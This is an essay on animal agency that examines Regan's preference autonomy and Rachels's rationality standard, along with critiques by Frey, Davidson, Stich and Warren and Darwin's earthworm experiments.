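# Preference autonomy and adaptive rationality as a standard for agency: Regan, Rachels and their critics

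## Agents, autonomy and the search for a lower standard

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely undergo events or react to them. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a being needs in order to have it. Many require language or moral judgement, or at least the ability to reflect on one's own wishes. Tom Regan and James Rachels, two American philosophers who wrote about animals, proposed standards that require none of these. Regan held in 1983 that an individual is autonomous if it has preferences and can initiate action to satisfy them. Rachels held in 1990 that behaviour is rational if the individual can find new ways to get what it wants when circumstances change. The lawyer Steven Wise, in *Hardly a Revolution* (1998), cited the two passages together in a footnote as examples of what he called "realistic autonomy". Some readers also treat these passages as accounts of agency.

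A thermostat closes a circuit when the room falls below 19 degrees, and the heater comes on. A dog finds that the gate it uses every morning is shut, so it goes through a gap in the hedge. A woman who has wanted a promotion for years begins to wonder whether she ought to want it. Most people would say that the thermostat only reacts, that the dog is doing something, and that the woman is doing something the dog cannot do. It is much harder to say what distinguishes the dog from the thermostat, or the woman from the dog, and whether either difference matters for agency.

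### The basic terms

Causing things to happen is not enough to make something an agent. The sun causes sunburn and vinegar curdles milk, as Luca Ferrero points out in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), but neither is an agent in the sense that interests philosophers, who want to separate doings from mere happenings. In the usual narrow sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces back to Aristotle and Hume, agency is acting intentionally, and a desire and a belief together explain an intentional action. The desire supplies a goal. To believe something is to take the world to be a certain way, and the relevant belief here is about how to reach the goal. For example, a dog may go to a hedge because it wants to be out in the lane and believes that the hedge has a gap in it. Without the desire it would have no reason to go near the hedge, and without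 the belief it would probably stay and scratch at the gate. A preference is a comparative desire, such as the dog's desire to be in the lane rather than in the garden.

These definitions do not mention language, but some philosophers have held that only language users can have the mental states involved. One was Donald Davidson, whose work underlies the desire-and-belief account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others would credit an animal with beliefs and desires wherever that best explains its behaviour. Regan and Rachels both need something like this second view, because each starts with an individual that already prefers or wants something.

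Agency is a capacity, so a sleeping dog is still an agent. An agent can also have things happen to it. If a spasm jerks a woman's arm, the movement is not her action, even though she is an agent.

"Moral agent" is a narrower term. In a passage that follows the *Introduction to Part One* of an animal ethics anthology, Regan defines moral agents as those who can apply impartial moral principles to decide what they ought to do, and can then freely choose whether to do it. This makes it fair to hold them accountable. Moral patients, in Regan's use, lack these abilities and so can do neither right nor wrong, but moral agents can treat them rightly or wrongly. A child who is brutally beaten is wronged, even if she is too young to do wrong herself. If the dog bites the postman, it does harm, perhaps serious, and others may restrain it by force, but it has done nothing wrong. In a wider sense, now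 common, a moral patient is any being that others can wrong, so the woman is both a moral agent and a moral patient.

### Kantian autonomy

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and the Greeks used the word for cities that governed themselves. Immanuel Kant made autonomy a central property of persons. A being has Kantian autonomy if it can examine its reasons and act on those that it could will everyone in the same position to act on.

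The second half of that definition needs some argument, because it is not obvious why ruling oneself should involve everyone else. Suppose a man refuses to lie because a lie would damage his reputation. He follows a rule, but it binds him only as long as he cares what people think of him. A wish he happens to have, together with facts about how reputations work, determines what he does. Kant called this heteronomy, rule by something other than oneself, and he counted a person's own feelings and inclinations among the outside influences. If we set aside every reason whose force depends on what a particular person happens to want, what remains cannot favour anyone's special ends. It can require only that the rule be fit for every rational being to adopt. A man who refuses to lie because he could not will lying as a rule for everyone is, in Kant's sense, giving himself a law.

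The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative* describes Kant's autonomous will as negatively free, because appetite and the hope of happiness do not determine it, and positively free, because it acts on its own law. Kant held that moral laws are exactly the universal and necessary laws that such a will produces. He therefore equated autonomy with the capacity for morality, and he thought that every rational being has this capacity in full, even if many fail to live by it.

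The dog fails this test at the start. It may well have a reason to go round by the hedge, but it does not recognise it as a reason. Ferrero makes this point about a dog that chases somebody. No one could sensibly ask the dog for a justification. *Animals and Ethics*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that for Kant, desires can move both animals and humans, but only humans can stand back from their desires and choose which course to take.

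A two-year-old child also lacks Kantian autonomy. She can want a biscuit and push a chair across the kitchen to climb up to the tin. But she cannot ask whether wanting the biscuit is a good reason to climb, let alone whether she could will that everyone in her position do the same. Wise listed infants, many younger children, people in a persistent vegetative state and many people with severe mental disabilities among the humans who demonstrably lack this capacity. He added that no human adult has full Kantian autonomy all the time. This objection is weaker, because a Kantian can reply that an adult who loses her temper still has the capacity but is failing to use it. The same reply does not work for the two-year-old, who has not yet acquired the capacity.

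Kant placed the free will outside the order of cause and effect that governs everything we experience, which many critics find extravagant. Later Kantians have mostly dropped this metaphysics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* reports that Thomas Hill reads the separation of will from inclination as a claim about what ought to count as a reason for acting. This reading makes the standard more plausible but doesn't make it any easier for a dog or a child to meet.

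The woman with the promotion has stepped back from a desire and may form a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires, like that of a smoker who enjoys cigarettes but does not want to want them. Many recent philosophers would say that a person who can bring her desires into line with her second-order desires governs herself, and they call this personal autonomy. But she may decide by asking which sort of life would please her most, and then her choice still rests indirectly on inclination. Reflection is necessary for Kantian autonomy but does not guarantee it.

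### Three questions that are often run together

Much of the argument about animals and agency goes wrong because people confuse three questions: what makes something an agent, what makes an agent autonomous, and what moral status its agency gives it. In Kant's system, a single capacity largely settles all three. A being that can give itself the moral law is autonomous and a moral agent, and for the same reason it has dignity, so no one may treat it merely as a means. A dog lacks this capacity, so on Kant's view it has neither autonomy, moral agency nor dignity.

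Outside that system, the answers can differ. An addict who plans her day around the next dose is plainly an agent, often a skilled and persistent one. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) gives addiction as a standard example of a force that stops people from governing themselves. On many accounts she is not autonomous, though on some, an addict who does not object to her addiction still governs herself. Self-government does not guarantee moral understanding either. Most writers on personal autonomy allow that a thorough villain could be autonomous, and a person might govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong.

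Moral status is tied even more loosely to agency. On the analysis in *Moral Status*, a being has moral status only if others should not harm or disrespect it, for that being's own sake. A newborn baby hardly acts at all, yet almost everyone would grant it that status. Even Kantians can separate moral status from autonomy. Christine Korsgaard argues in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* that we must regard animals as ends in themselves, although she does not credit them with Kantian autonomy. The example of the baby does not settle whether agency is enough for moral status if the agent feels nothing.

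Regan's and Rachels's accounts both support inferences about agency, although each was writing about something else. Regan was defining a kind of autonomy, and his phrase "initiate action" already presupposes something that acts. If having preferences and acting to satisfy them is enough for that kind of autonomy, it must also be enough for agency, because nothing can be autonomous in that way without acting. Rachels was writing about when we may reasonably call behaviour rational. His account bears on agency because behaviour that is rational in his sense is in pursuit of something the individual wants.

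Both inferences give sufficient conditions for agency, so the dog counts as an agent. An account of agency must also give necessary conditions, since only those could exclude the thermostat. Anyone who reads the two passages as such an account changes their subject from autonomy or rationality to agency, and also turns "if" into "only if". The second change is a large one in Rachels's case. He offered finding new strategies as one of the chief ways rationality can show itself, which leaves room for others, and an animal with a single fixed way of getting food might still be acting when it uses that method.

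### Why philosophers and lawyers wanted a lower standard

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, writers who wanted moral standing or legal rights for animals faced a tradition that made such standing depend on reason or autonomy and denied both to animals. Their main reply was the argument from marginal cases. If lacking autonomy justifies denying animals any direct moral status, it also justifies denying it to infants, senile people and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Denying it to these people is not justified, so denying it to animals is not justified either. Some opponents pointed to the infant's potential or to the wishes senile people once had. A few, including R. G. Frey, accepted that some human beings lack this status, a conclusion most people would not accept. In a new preface to *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) wrote that Kant gave an equal right to respect only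 to moral agents, whereas he extended it to moral patients who have beliefs and desires and whose lives can go well or badly for them. Wise, a lawyer, kept the word "autonomy" because courts derived basic rights from dignity and dignity from autonomy. He therefore needed a sense of the word that fitted the people whose rights courts already protected.

The argument from marginal cases shows at most that Kantian autonomy is too high a standard for moral status, not that a lower kind of autonomy is the right standard. Peter Singer, the best-known animal ethicist of the period, based his case on the capacity for pleasure and pain rather than on autonomy. Regan himself listed preference autonomy as only one characteristic among several, including perception, memory, an emotional life and a sense of the future.

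A lower standard may also admit simple machines, a problem Kant never had. Among the marks of goal-directed movement, Ferrero lists some persistence, a readiness to adjust when something interferes, and stopping once the goal is reached. A thermostat shows all three, since it keeps the heater on while the room is cold, keeps it on longer if somebody opens a window, and switches it off at 19 degrees. Ferrero would like to exclude physical systems that merely tend towards an equilibrium, but he leaves open whether outward behaviour can ever distinguish them or whether we must look for an inner representation of the goal. Regan discussed a pinball table that lights up "Tilt!" when the player is too rough, and thought it a mistake to suppose that the table feels threatened. Descartes, as Gary Comstock recalls, took the same view of animals. An argument that excludes the pinball table by pointing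 to its mechanism may therefore exclude dogs as well.

A standard low enough to admit the dog may also admit the thermostat. Regan would have to reply that the thermostat has no preferences. This is surely right, but it excludes the thermostat only if "preference" means more than a tendency to bring about one state rather than another. Rachels's standard seems to do better, because when the heater breaks, the thermostat goes on closing the same circuit, whereas the dog at the shut gate tries something else. But an engineer could add a second heater and a switch that turns it on when the first one fails. We would then need an argument to show that the new strategy belonged to the engineer and not to the device.

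## Regan's preference autonomy

In the first two chapters of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan argued that many animals are conscious and have beliefs and desires. This gave him grounds for saying that a dog has preferences and a thermostat has none. He then explained what he meant by autonomy on pages 84 and 85, at the start of a chapter on animal welfare.

### The definition, clause by clause

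Regan's preference autonomy requires an individual to have preferences and the ability to "initiate action with a view to satisfying them". An individual has this ability if it can start an action because of its desires and its belief, "rightly or wrongly", that the action will satisfy them. When Wise quoted the passage, he left out an important part, in which Regan introduced the name "preference autonomy" and added that an individual can have it without being autonomous in Kant's sense. Regan was therefore deliberately setting a lower standard than Kant's.

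Regan used "preference" to mean something an individual wants or likes. Economists often infer preferences from choices alone, and in that sense a thermostat set to 19 degrees could be said to prefer 19 to 17. It has no preference in Regan's sense, because it is not pleased when the room reaches 19 degrees the way the dog is pleased when it gets out into the lane. The requirement to have preferences also excludes a person in a persistent vegetative state who still blinks and swallows but no longer wants anything.

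An individual may have preferences but be unable to act on them. A completely paralysed patient may badly want somebody to open the window, but she does not meet Regan's definition because she cannot initiate any action, even if her mind is as clear as ever. A chained dog can still initiate action and lacks only the opportunity. An action can count as initiated even when something outside prompts it. The shut gate prompts the dog to go to the hedge, much as the cold prompts the thermostat to close its circuit, but what matters for Regan is that the dog goes because of something it wants.

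A desire can cause a movement that satisfies it without the animal acting for that purpose. Suppose the dog wants to get out so much that it trembles against the gate and shakes the latch loose. The dog did not tremble in order to open the gate. The words "with a view to" exclude this case, but the word "because", which Regan used in his explanation, would not exclude it by itself. He did not say in the passage what else acting for a purpose involves, and philosophers of action still disagree about it.

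Regan's last requirement is a belief about how to satisfy the preference. His phrase "rightly or wrongly" allows the belief to be false. If the gardener wired up the gap in the hedge last night, the dog's trip to the hedge will fail, but it is still an action. An individual that wanted things but had no idea, true or false, of how to get them would not qualify. It is harder than one might expect to say whether a thermostat meets this requirement. With a candle burning underneath, it leaves the heater off in a cold room, and its owner may well say that it has made a mistake, although the metal strip inside has only bent as warm metal does. To call this a false belief, we would need an account of what beliefs are, and Regan's opponents asked for the same thing in the case of dogs.

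For Regan, preference autonomy does not require a plan of life or a second method when the usual one fails. A dog that knew only one way into a lane and never found another would still have it.

### From consciousness to belief and desire

The philosopher Dan Egonsson (1986) noted in a review of the book that Regan's main opponents in these early chapters were Descartes and the utilitarian R. G. Frey. Both took a restrictive view of what goes on in animals' minds. Descartes argued from parsimony, the principle that if two theories explain and predict the same facts equally well, we should take the one that makes fewer assumptions. Regan accepted this principle and used it himself to reject the idea that a pinball table is angry, but Descartes also used it to deny that dogs feel anger.

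Regan named his reply after Julien Offray de La Mettrie, an eighteenth-century French materialist. If physiology alone can explain everything a dog does, it can presumably explain everything a person does, and parsimony would then require us to deny human consciousness too. Descartes thought that speech set humans apart, but babies are conscious before they can talk. A thorough sceptic could accept the comparison and doubt that either dogs or people are conscious, so the argument does not prove that dogs are. Comstock writes in *La Mettrie's Objection* that Regan set this sceptic aside, which he thought a work of moral philosophy was entitled to do. If nobody controls what they do, there is little point in asking how anybody ought to treat animals.

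Regan's positive argument for animal consciousness is cumulative. It is common sense that many animals are conscious, and Regan thought Descartes had failed to discredit this belief. People ordinarily say that a dog is hungry or wants to go out, and he saw no good reason for them to stop. They can say this without believing that dogs have immortal souls, so the question does not depend on religion. Animals also behave as we would expect conscious beings to behave. Finally, evolution gives a theoretical reason to expect consciousness in other species. If consciousness helped our ancestors survive, and if we inherited our nervous systems from animals built much as we are, it would be strange for consciousness to have appeared only in us.

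These considerations differ a good deal in weight. Ordinary language is weak evidence, since people also say that a car doesn't want to start. Behaviour can't show whether a dog is conscious, because a Cartesian automaton would, by design, behave just as a conscious dog does. Most of the support comes from the evolutionary argument, which is strongest for mammals, whose brains most resemble ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* reports that the subject has remained controversial among many scientists, even taboo, while others have found new ways to study it. Regan did not need scientific agreement, because he claimed only that the reasons for attributing consciousness to these animals are better than the reasons for denying it, which seems right about dogs.

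Consciousness alone does not amount to preference autonomy. An animal might feel cold without having any belief about where it could get warm. Regan therefore argued that beliefs and desires are the best explanation of what mammals do. The dog goes to the hedge when the gate is shut and not when it is open. It stays in its basket if it has just come back from a long walk. If a neighbour behaved like this we would explain it by what she wanted and what she took to be the case, and Regan thought the burden was on anyone who proposed a different kind of explanation for the dog. A chain of stimulus and response could account for any one of these episodes, but it would need a fresh link for each. (Psychologists have since devised laboratory tests that can tell the two explanations apart in some cases.)

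Regan also argued that a dog heading for a gap it cannot yet see must remember the gap and expect something to happen when it gets there. If it can recognise other gaps as ways through, it has some kind of general concept. He inferred that an animal which acts now to satisfy a desire later must be aware of itself as the one whose desire it will satisfy. This last step is the weakest, because the dog may want to be in the lane, and expect to be there shortly, without thinking of itself as a creature with a future. Preference autonomy doesn't depend on this step, since the definition requires only a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Self-awareness belongs to the longer list of capacities that Regan used later in the book.

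Regan had in mind "mentally normal mammals of a year or more". He explained in his 2004 preface that nobody knows where awareness begins and that he had never tried to say. He chose a line that would cause as little argument as possible, since these animals are above the true line, wherever it lies. He excluded amoebae and paramecia, which in his view are in the world but not aware of it. He complained of critics who took him to mean that only mammals qualify. By 2004 he thought there was abundant reason to include birds, and that fish might belong as well.

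### The objection from language

In *Interests and Rights* (1980), Frey insisted that animals can suffer and so must be conscious (quoted in Animal Ethics' 2008 blog post *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering*). But he thought they lack the reflective awareness that lets us see our experiences and acts as our own. Regan described Frey's picture of the animal mind as coming "within a whisker" of Descartes's, because Frey left animals with pleasant and painful sensations and very little else. The comparison is harsh on Frey about pain but accurate about preferences, which Regan's definition requires.

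Frey's argument starts with a book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes his collection lacks one. According to Frey, the collector believes that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. On this analysis, someone who says that a cat believes the door is locked is saying that the cat holds the sentence "The door is locked" to be true. But a cat has no sentences to hold true, Frey argues, so it has no beliefs, and since desires depend on beliefs, it has no desires either.

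Frey also argued against crediting animals with simple desires that require no beliefs, such as a dog simply wanting a bone. Either the dog is aware that it has the desire or it is not. If it is aware, it must be self-conscious, which Frey thought impossible for a creature without language. If it is unaware, then all its desires are unconscious, and Frey saw no good reason to think it has any.

There are reasons to take the sentence theory of belief seriously, though it is easy to make it look silly. Beliefs are true or false, as sentences are, and they seem to be as finely divided as sentences. A woman may believe that the man at her door is the postman without believing that he is her landlord's brother, although he is both, and what she says will show which of these she believes. It is much less obvious what a dog could do at the door to show whether it took the man for one or the other.

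Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion without treating beliefs as attitudes to sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lists his arguments, with those of Hume and Descartes, among the historically influential views of animal thought. His best-known argument appears in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and again in "Rational Animals" (1982). In his example, a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket empties the pocket and is surprised to find nothing. To be surprised in this sense, the man has to notice that his belief was false, which requires the concept of a belief as something that may be true or false. Davidson held that a creature that could never be surprised in this way would have no beliefs. He also held that we get the idea of a truth independent of what we think only by interpreting what other people say. He concluded that belief requires the concept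 of belief, which in turn requires language.

Stephen Stich's objection, in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979), is that we may be unable to say what an animal believes. Suppose that Fido, who is digging in the yard, believes that there is a bone there. Our concept of a bone depends on many other beliefs, for example that bones are parts of skeletons, that living animals grow them, and that a plastic replica isn't one. Fido presumably has none of these, so it is unclear why his belief should count as being about bones. Stich saw the appeal of the ordinary view that animals have beliefs, because something in Fido seems to guide his digging much as a belief would guide ours. But a belief is always a belief that something is the case, so if we can never say what Fido believes, we may wonder whether we are entitled to say that he believes anything.

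### How well Regan's replies work

Regan's best answer to Frey is that children must have some beliefs before they can learn to talk. When a father holds up a ball and says "ball", the child will learn nothing unless she already believes that there is a thing in front of her and that her father is doing something with it. If nobody could have beliefs before having sentences, it is hard to see how anybody could come to have sentences. And if a child can have beliefs before language, Frey's general reason for denying them to a dog fails.

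Frey could reply that the child at first has only responses, and acquires beliefs when she learns words. But these responses would have to vary with what she sees, combine with her desires to produce her actions, and be mistaken when appearances are misleading. Regan's definition needs a state that does all this, and it matters little whether Frey would call that state a "belief".

The sentence theory has other problems. An English farmer and a Japanese farmer can both believe that it is raining, though there may be no sentence they both understand. If Frey answers that each accepts a sentence with the same meaning, then the shared belief seems to lie in the meaning, and he needs a new argument to show that only speakers can grasp it. The theory also leads to a regress, because if believing that the door is locked consists in believing that a certain sentence is true, then that second belief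 must consist in believing that a further sentence is true, and so on without end. In *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position*, the American philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who was no follower of Regan's, rightly judged his rebuttal of Frey to be one of the strongest parts of the book.

Davidson is harder to answer, because he did not identify beliefs with sentences held true. The argument from language learning still puts some pressure on him, but it does not address his claim that a believer must understand the possibility of error, which is where his argument is most open to attack. When the dog finds wire across the gap, it stops, sniffs along the hedge and goes back to scratch at the gate. It was wrong about the gap and has corrected its mistake. Davidson would say that it has only changed its behaviour, since it never thought of itself as mistaken. Yet this assumes that being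 wrong requires knowing what it is to be wrong, and small children are strong evidence against that. Three-year-olds talk fluently about where their toys are, but most of them fail the standard tests of whether they understand that another person can believe something false. Applying Davidson's condition strictly may mean denying beliefs to children who are already telling us what they believe. Some later experiments suggest that even infants have some understanding of false belief, which would help Davidson with the children but would not support his link between belief and language.

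Regan answered Stich by proposing that we have concepts to a greater or lesser degree. If having the concept of a bone were all or nothing, and "all" meant everything an educated adult believes about bones, then Fido would lack it, but so would a toddler and perhaps anyone who has never studied anatomy. In Regan's view, Fido shares part of our concept because he believes that choosing a bone is connected with satisfying his desire for a certain taste, and he goes for the bone accordingly. Regan called this a preference-belief. We share it, though we believe a great deal more about bones. Regan also thought we could learn more about the dog's concept by offering Fido a range of objects, seeing which he treats as bones, and looking for the chemical and geometrical properties those objects have in common.

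This partly meets the objection, because it shows that we can say something about what Fido believes and refine it by experiment. It doesn't show how he thinks of the bone. If everything in his yard that smells of marrow is also hard and white, we can't tell from his choices there which of these features matters to him. A patient experimenter could separate the features, but some uncertainty would remain, as it does with people. Stich himself, in a book published the same year as Regan's, described an old woman, Mrs T, who had lost so much of her memory that she could say President McKinley had been assassinated but not whether he was dead. It is difficult to state what she believed about McKinley, but few would conclude that she had no beliefs.

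Regan also made the dog's belief more complicated than he needed to. To believe that bones satisfy a desire for a certain taste, Fido would apparently have to think about his own desires, which brings back Frey's and Davidson's objections. Fido could instead believe that the thing to chew is under that patch of earth. Regan's definition does include the belief that an action will satisfy one's desires, but a dog can meet the definition if we read this as an observer's description. Fido wants the bone and takes digging to be the way to get it, and the observer adds that getting the bone would satisfy that desire.

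### How autonomy enters welfare

Regan discussed the autonomy of animals before their interests, benefits and harms because he wanted to show that words like "welfare" mean the same when we apply them to a dog as to a person. A plant needs water but does not care whether it gets any. An individual with preferences can be pleased or frustrated by what happens, and if it can also act on those preferences, it helps determine how its life goes.

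Regan held that welfare involves more than satisfying preferences, because what an animal wants may be bad for it. A dog may want chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs. He therefore distinguished between what an individual takes an interest in and what is in its interest. In a passage he quoted again in his 2004 preface, he argued that the quality of a life depends on the harmonious satisfaction of those preferences that it is in the individual's interest to have satisfied. He granted that humans have more numerous and varied sources of satisfaction, but he thought the same categories applied to humans and animals.

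For Regan, individuals live well to the extent that they pursue and obtain what they prefer, take satisfaction in doing so, and pursue things that are good for them. Because pursuit is part of living well, one can harm an animal without causing it pain. A wolf in a small cage may be warm, well fed and free from pain, but it has almost nothing to pursue. Regan called such harms deprivations, and they can occur even if the animal does not know what it is missing. Without the concept of preference autonomy, he would have found it much harder to say what the wolf had lost. One could still disagree about how serious the loss is if the wolf never feels it.

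### The subject-of-a-life criterion and Warren's objection

Much later in the book, on page 243, Regan returns to the ability to act on one's desires, listing it among the characteristics of a subject-of-a-life. He argues that every subject-of-a-life has inherent value, which does not depend on how useful the individual is to others or how pleasant its experiences are. Subjects-of-a-life have beliefs, desires, perception, memory and a sense of the future, including their own. They have interests and an emotional life, with feelings of pleasure and pain. They can initiate action in pursuit of their goals. They remain the same psychological individual over time, and their lives go well or badly for them regardless of their usefulness to others.

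Preference autonomy is only one item on Regan's list because he was trying to describe somebody to whom things matter, and acting is only part of that. The paralysed patient who wants the window open cannot initiate action, yet her day can be wretched or bearable, and nobody would say that she has lost her value. Strictly, she does not satisfy the whole list, but this is not a problem for Regan because he offered the criterion as a sufficient condition for inherent value, not a necessary one. An individual that fails it may have inherent value on other grounds, although he did not explain in any detail what those would be.

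Comstock (1992), in *The Moral Irrelevance of Autonomy*, overlooked this when he described Regan as putting as much weight on autonomy as Frey did. By then Frey was defending a more demanding idea of autonomy, as control over the shape of one's life, to argue that animals' lives have less value than those of normal adult humans. Comstock read Regan as replying that animals do have autonomy, of the preference kind, and that we must therefore give them moral consideration. He thought this reply was a mistake because it keeps autonomy as the test for moral consideration and merely loosens the test. But Regan's argument for animals' rights rests on the whole list and the notion of inherent value, and would lose very little without the word "autonomy". Comstock's warning applies better to writers who rest an animal's moral standing solely on the definition on pages 84 and 85.

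Warren accepted most of what Regan said about the minds of mammals but objected to the theory of inherent value he built on it. On that theory, an individual either has inherent value or does not, and all who have it have it equally. This requires a sharp boundary between the creatures that have it and those that do not, but the capacities on Regan's list come in degrees. Warren observed that fish do some things that are hard to explain unless they have beliefs and desires, yet they show little sign of self-awareness or of looking ahead. She found spiders more puzzling still. She would not quite rule out some kind of sentience even in the paramecium, a single-celled organism that Regan dismissed in a sentence, because it moves about so briskly in search of food. On Regan's theory, a spider must have either the same right to life as a human being or no such right, and Warren complained that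 "only the gods know" which.

She also asked why the list should be so long. If subjects-of-a-life have inherent value because their lives can go better or worse for them, then any creature that can feel pleasure and pain would seem to have it too, however simple its mind. Regan had no convincing answer. He had already said that the criterion was sufficient but not necessary, so simpler creatures could still have inherent value, but this doesn't settle whether they do.

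Regan advised that in doubtful cases we give the animal the benefit of the doubt and treat it as a subject-of-a-life. Warren objected that in many climates people can hardly live without killing mosquitoes and cockroaches, and few can afford to have someone sweep ants from the path ahead of them. If we cannot give every insect the benefit of the doubt, we need another line to mark where it stops, and that line will be no easier to draw. She preferred to say that many kinds of animals have rights, but that these rights vary in strength and are usually weaker than those of persons.

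Her objection is much stronger against equal inherent value than against preference autonomy. We do not need a sharp boundary to say that a dog acts and a thermostat does not. A fish might have a handful of preferences and a few crude beliefs about how to satisfy them, and so be an agent to a small degree. No equal right to life follows from that, so it matters little exactly where preferences end. It can still be hard in practice to tell whether an animal has preferences. A spider that runs to a shaking thread may want the fly and believe that it will find it there, or it may only be responding to the shaking. For Regan the difference depends on what the spider wants and believes, but his definition includes no test, behavioural or otherwise, for whether it has those wants and beliefs.

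## Rachels on rationality when circumstances change

In *Created from Animals* (1990), Rachels asks whether humans are the only rational animals. His standard for rationality (p. 147; see also p. 140) concerns how an animal behaves when circumstances change. For example, an observer can watch what a spider does when its thread breaks, even if they can't tell whether it wants the fly.

### Four steps and two qualifications

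Rachels described a sequence in which an individual wants something and has a strategy that gets it in the present circumstances. When the circumstances change so that the strategy no longer works, the individual devises another that does. The dog that goes through the hedge when the gate is shut fits every step of this sequence.

The goal has to stay the same throughout. If the dog finds the gate shut and goes off to chew a slipper, it has switched goals instead of finding a new way into the lane. The change must also make the old strategy fail. If the gate and the hedge are both open and the dog uses each on different days, we learn little about how it would cope if it lost one of them.

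"Devise" is the hardest word to pin down. The dog might stand at the shut gate for a moment and then walk straight to the hedge, as if it had worked out the answer. Or it might scratch at the gate, nose along the fence and eventually find the gap. The four steps do not require planning in advance, and a standard that excluded all trial and error would exclude much of what people do when learning to use a new phone. But the attempts must be attempts to get X. An animal that thrashes about whatever happens has not devised a way out, even if it sometimes gets free.

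Rachels added that the individual must cope with "a sufficient number" of changes. A single success might be luck, or a built-in response that happened to fit. Requiring success every time would be unreasonable, because nobody achieves it. If the gate is shut, the gap wired up and the fence too high to jump, the dog can't leave the garden, and neither could a perfectly rational person of the same size and shape.

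He also held that failure at one point does not cancel rationality elsewhere. People who doubt that animals reason like to collect stories of animals behaving stupidly. Darwin's chapter on earthworms, available online as Friends of Darwin's *Habits of Worms*, describes a pike that spent three months dashing itself against a sheet of glass to get at the minnows on the other side, squirrels that patted nuts on a wooden floor as though they had just buried them, and a digger wasp that gave up on its prey when the parts it usually gripped were missing. But a surgeon who deals calmly with one complication after another may, on her way home, keep pushing a door marked "pull". We conclude that she wasn't thinking about the door, not that she wasn't thinking in the operating theatre.

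Under Rachels's qualification, an animal's failures are no reason to dismiss its successes, but this helps only if the animal has some successes. The surgeon makes one mistake among thousands of successes, whereas some insects may fail almost wherever anyone interferes with their routine.

### A difference of degree

*Created from Animals* is mainly about the implications of Darwin's theory for traditional morality. According to Rachels, two beliefs supported the idea that human life has a special worth: that God made humans in his own image, and that only humans are rational. He argued that evolution takes away the grounds for both beliefs, without claiming that it strictly disproves either. If humans descended from other animals by many small modifications, we should expect other species to have the ingredients of human reason, though usually to a lesser degree. Rachels had already argued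 in a 1976 essay that animals have an interest in liberty. In the book, he concluded that how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics and not on its species.

Rachels's standard of rationality fits Darwin's view that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind", because one individual can satisfy the standard more fully than another. A dog, for example, may cope with three kinds of obstacle and a chimpanzee with thirty. Animals may also differ in how unfamiliar an obstacle they can handle.

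Rachels's test of rationality is surprisingly close to one that Descartes used to reach the opposite conclusion. As History Today's *The Intelligence of Earthworms* explains, Descartes took reason to be the capacity to apply general principles to different situations, and he thought animals lacked it because they could not apply what they knew to unfamiliar ones. He described reason as a universal instrument that would serve in any contingency, so an individual either has it or does not. Rachels asked only for success in a sufficient number of contingencies, which makes rationality a matter of degree.

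X stays fixed through all four steps, so the standard measures how well an individual pursues a goal, not whether it can question one. It therefore doesn't show that humans differ from other animals only in degree. The woman who wonders whether she ought to want her promotion is questioning her goal, which differs in kind from finding any number of new routes into the lane. Rachels could grant this, because the tradition he was attacking had denied that animals reason at all, and he needed only to show that they reason to some extent.

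### Darwin's earthworms

Darwin looked for intelligence in earthworms, which are much further from humans than dogs are. Earthworms plug the mouths of their burrows with leaves and stalks. Darwin had no doubt that the urge to do so was instinctive, but he was interested in which end went in first. A man stuffing leaves into a narrow hole would usually start with the pointed end. Darwin reasoned that worms acting from a fixed instinct would treat every leaf alike, while worms acting at random would show no consistent preference.

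Darwin pulled 227 withered leaves out of worm burrows and found that the worms had drawn in 80 per cent by the tip, 9 per cent by the base and 11 per cent by the middle. They treated the leaves of rhododendron, a foreign plant, differently. Darwin's son William judged that 65 per cent of the fallen rhododendron leaves in his garden would go in more easily by the base, and worms had drawn in 66 per cent of another 91 that way. They had departed from their usual practice in about the right proportion. But the two figures come from different leaves, so they do not show that the worms chose the easier end of each one.

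Darwin also wanted an object that no worm's ancestors could have met. He cut triangles out of writing paper, with sides three inches long and a base of either an inch or half an inch, and rubbed them with raw fat so that the dew would not make them limp. He removed the plugs from burrows, scattered triangles nearby at night, and recorded which third of each triangle the worms had drawn in. He also gave triangles to worms in a warm room.

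| Triangles | Number | By the tip | By the middle | By the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All those outdoors | 303 | 62% | 15% | 23% |
| Broad | 120 | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Narrow | 183 | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| Warm room | 63 | 44% | 22% | 33% |

Random seizing should have favoured the base, because the bottom inch of a triangle has about five times the area of the top inch, and two corners instead of one. (The middle and base figures for the broad triangles do not fit the totals in the top row. They would fit if Darwin had accidentally swapped them, and the preference for the tip would remain.)

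The worms might have tried the base first, failed, and then taken hold of the tip. Darwin checked for this by looking for damage. Triangles that had gone in by the base were crumpled and dirty, and soaking them did not remove the marks. Of 89 triangles that had gone in by the tip, only 7 had creases at the base. He concluded that the worms had not usually tried the base first.

Darwin thought he had excluded chance, a special instinct, and trial and error. The remaining explanation was that a worm forms some rough notion of an object's shape, perhaps by feeling it with the front of its body. He was willing to call such a worm intelligent because it would act "in nearly the same manner as would a man under similar circumstances".

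Darwin's own work with pine needles suggests that his argument by elimination left out an alternative. Pine needles grow in pairs joined at the base. Worms almost always draw them in by the base, which is sensible because if a worm pulled one needle by its point, the other would catch on the ground. Darwin glued or tied the points together so that either end would work equally well, but the worms still drew in 85 per cent of 271 pairs by the base. He inferred that something about the base attracted them. A worm may therefore do the sensible thing with a pine needle by following an attractive taste or smell, without any notion of the needle's shape.

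Later zoologists pursued this possibility, as Natural History's *Darwin's Worms* (1958) recounts. In 1904 Elise Hanel trimmed lime leaves so that the tip was broad and the base narrow. The worms still took them by the tip, so she suspected a chemical cue. But a chemical cue could hardly explain her results with paper, where the worms usually took the sharpest corner. She proposed that a worm crawls round the edge and responds automatically to the succession of long and short sides.

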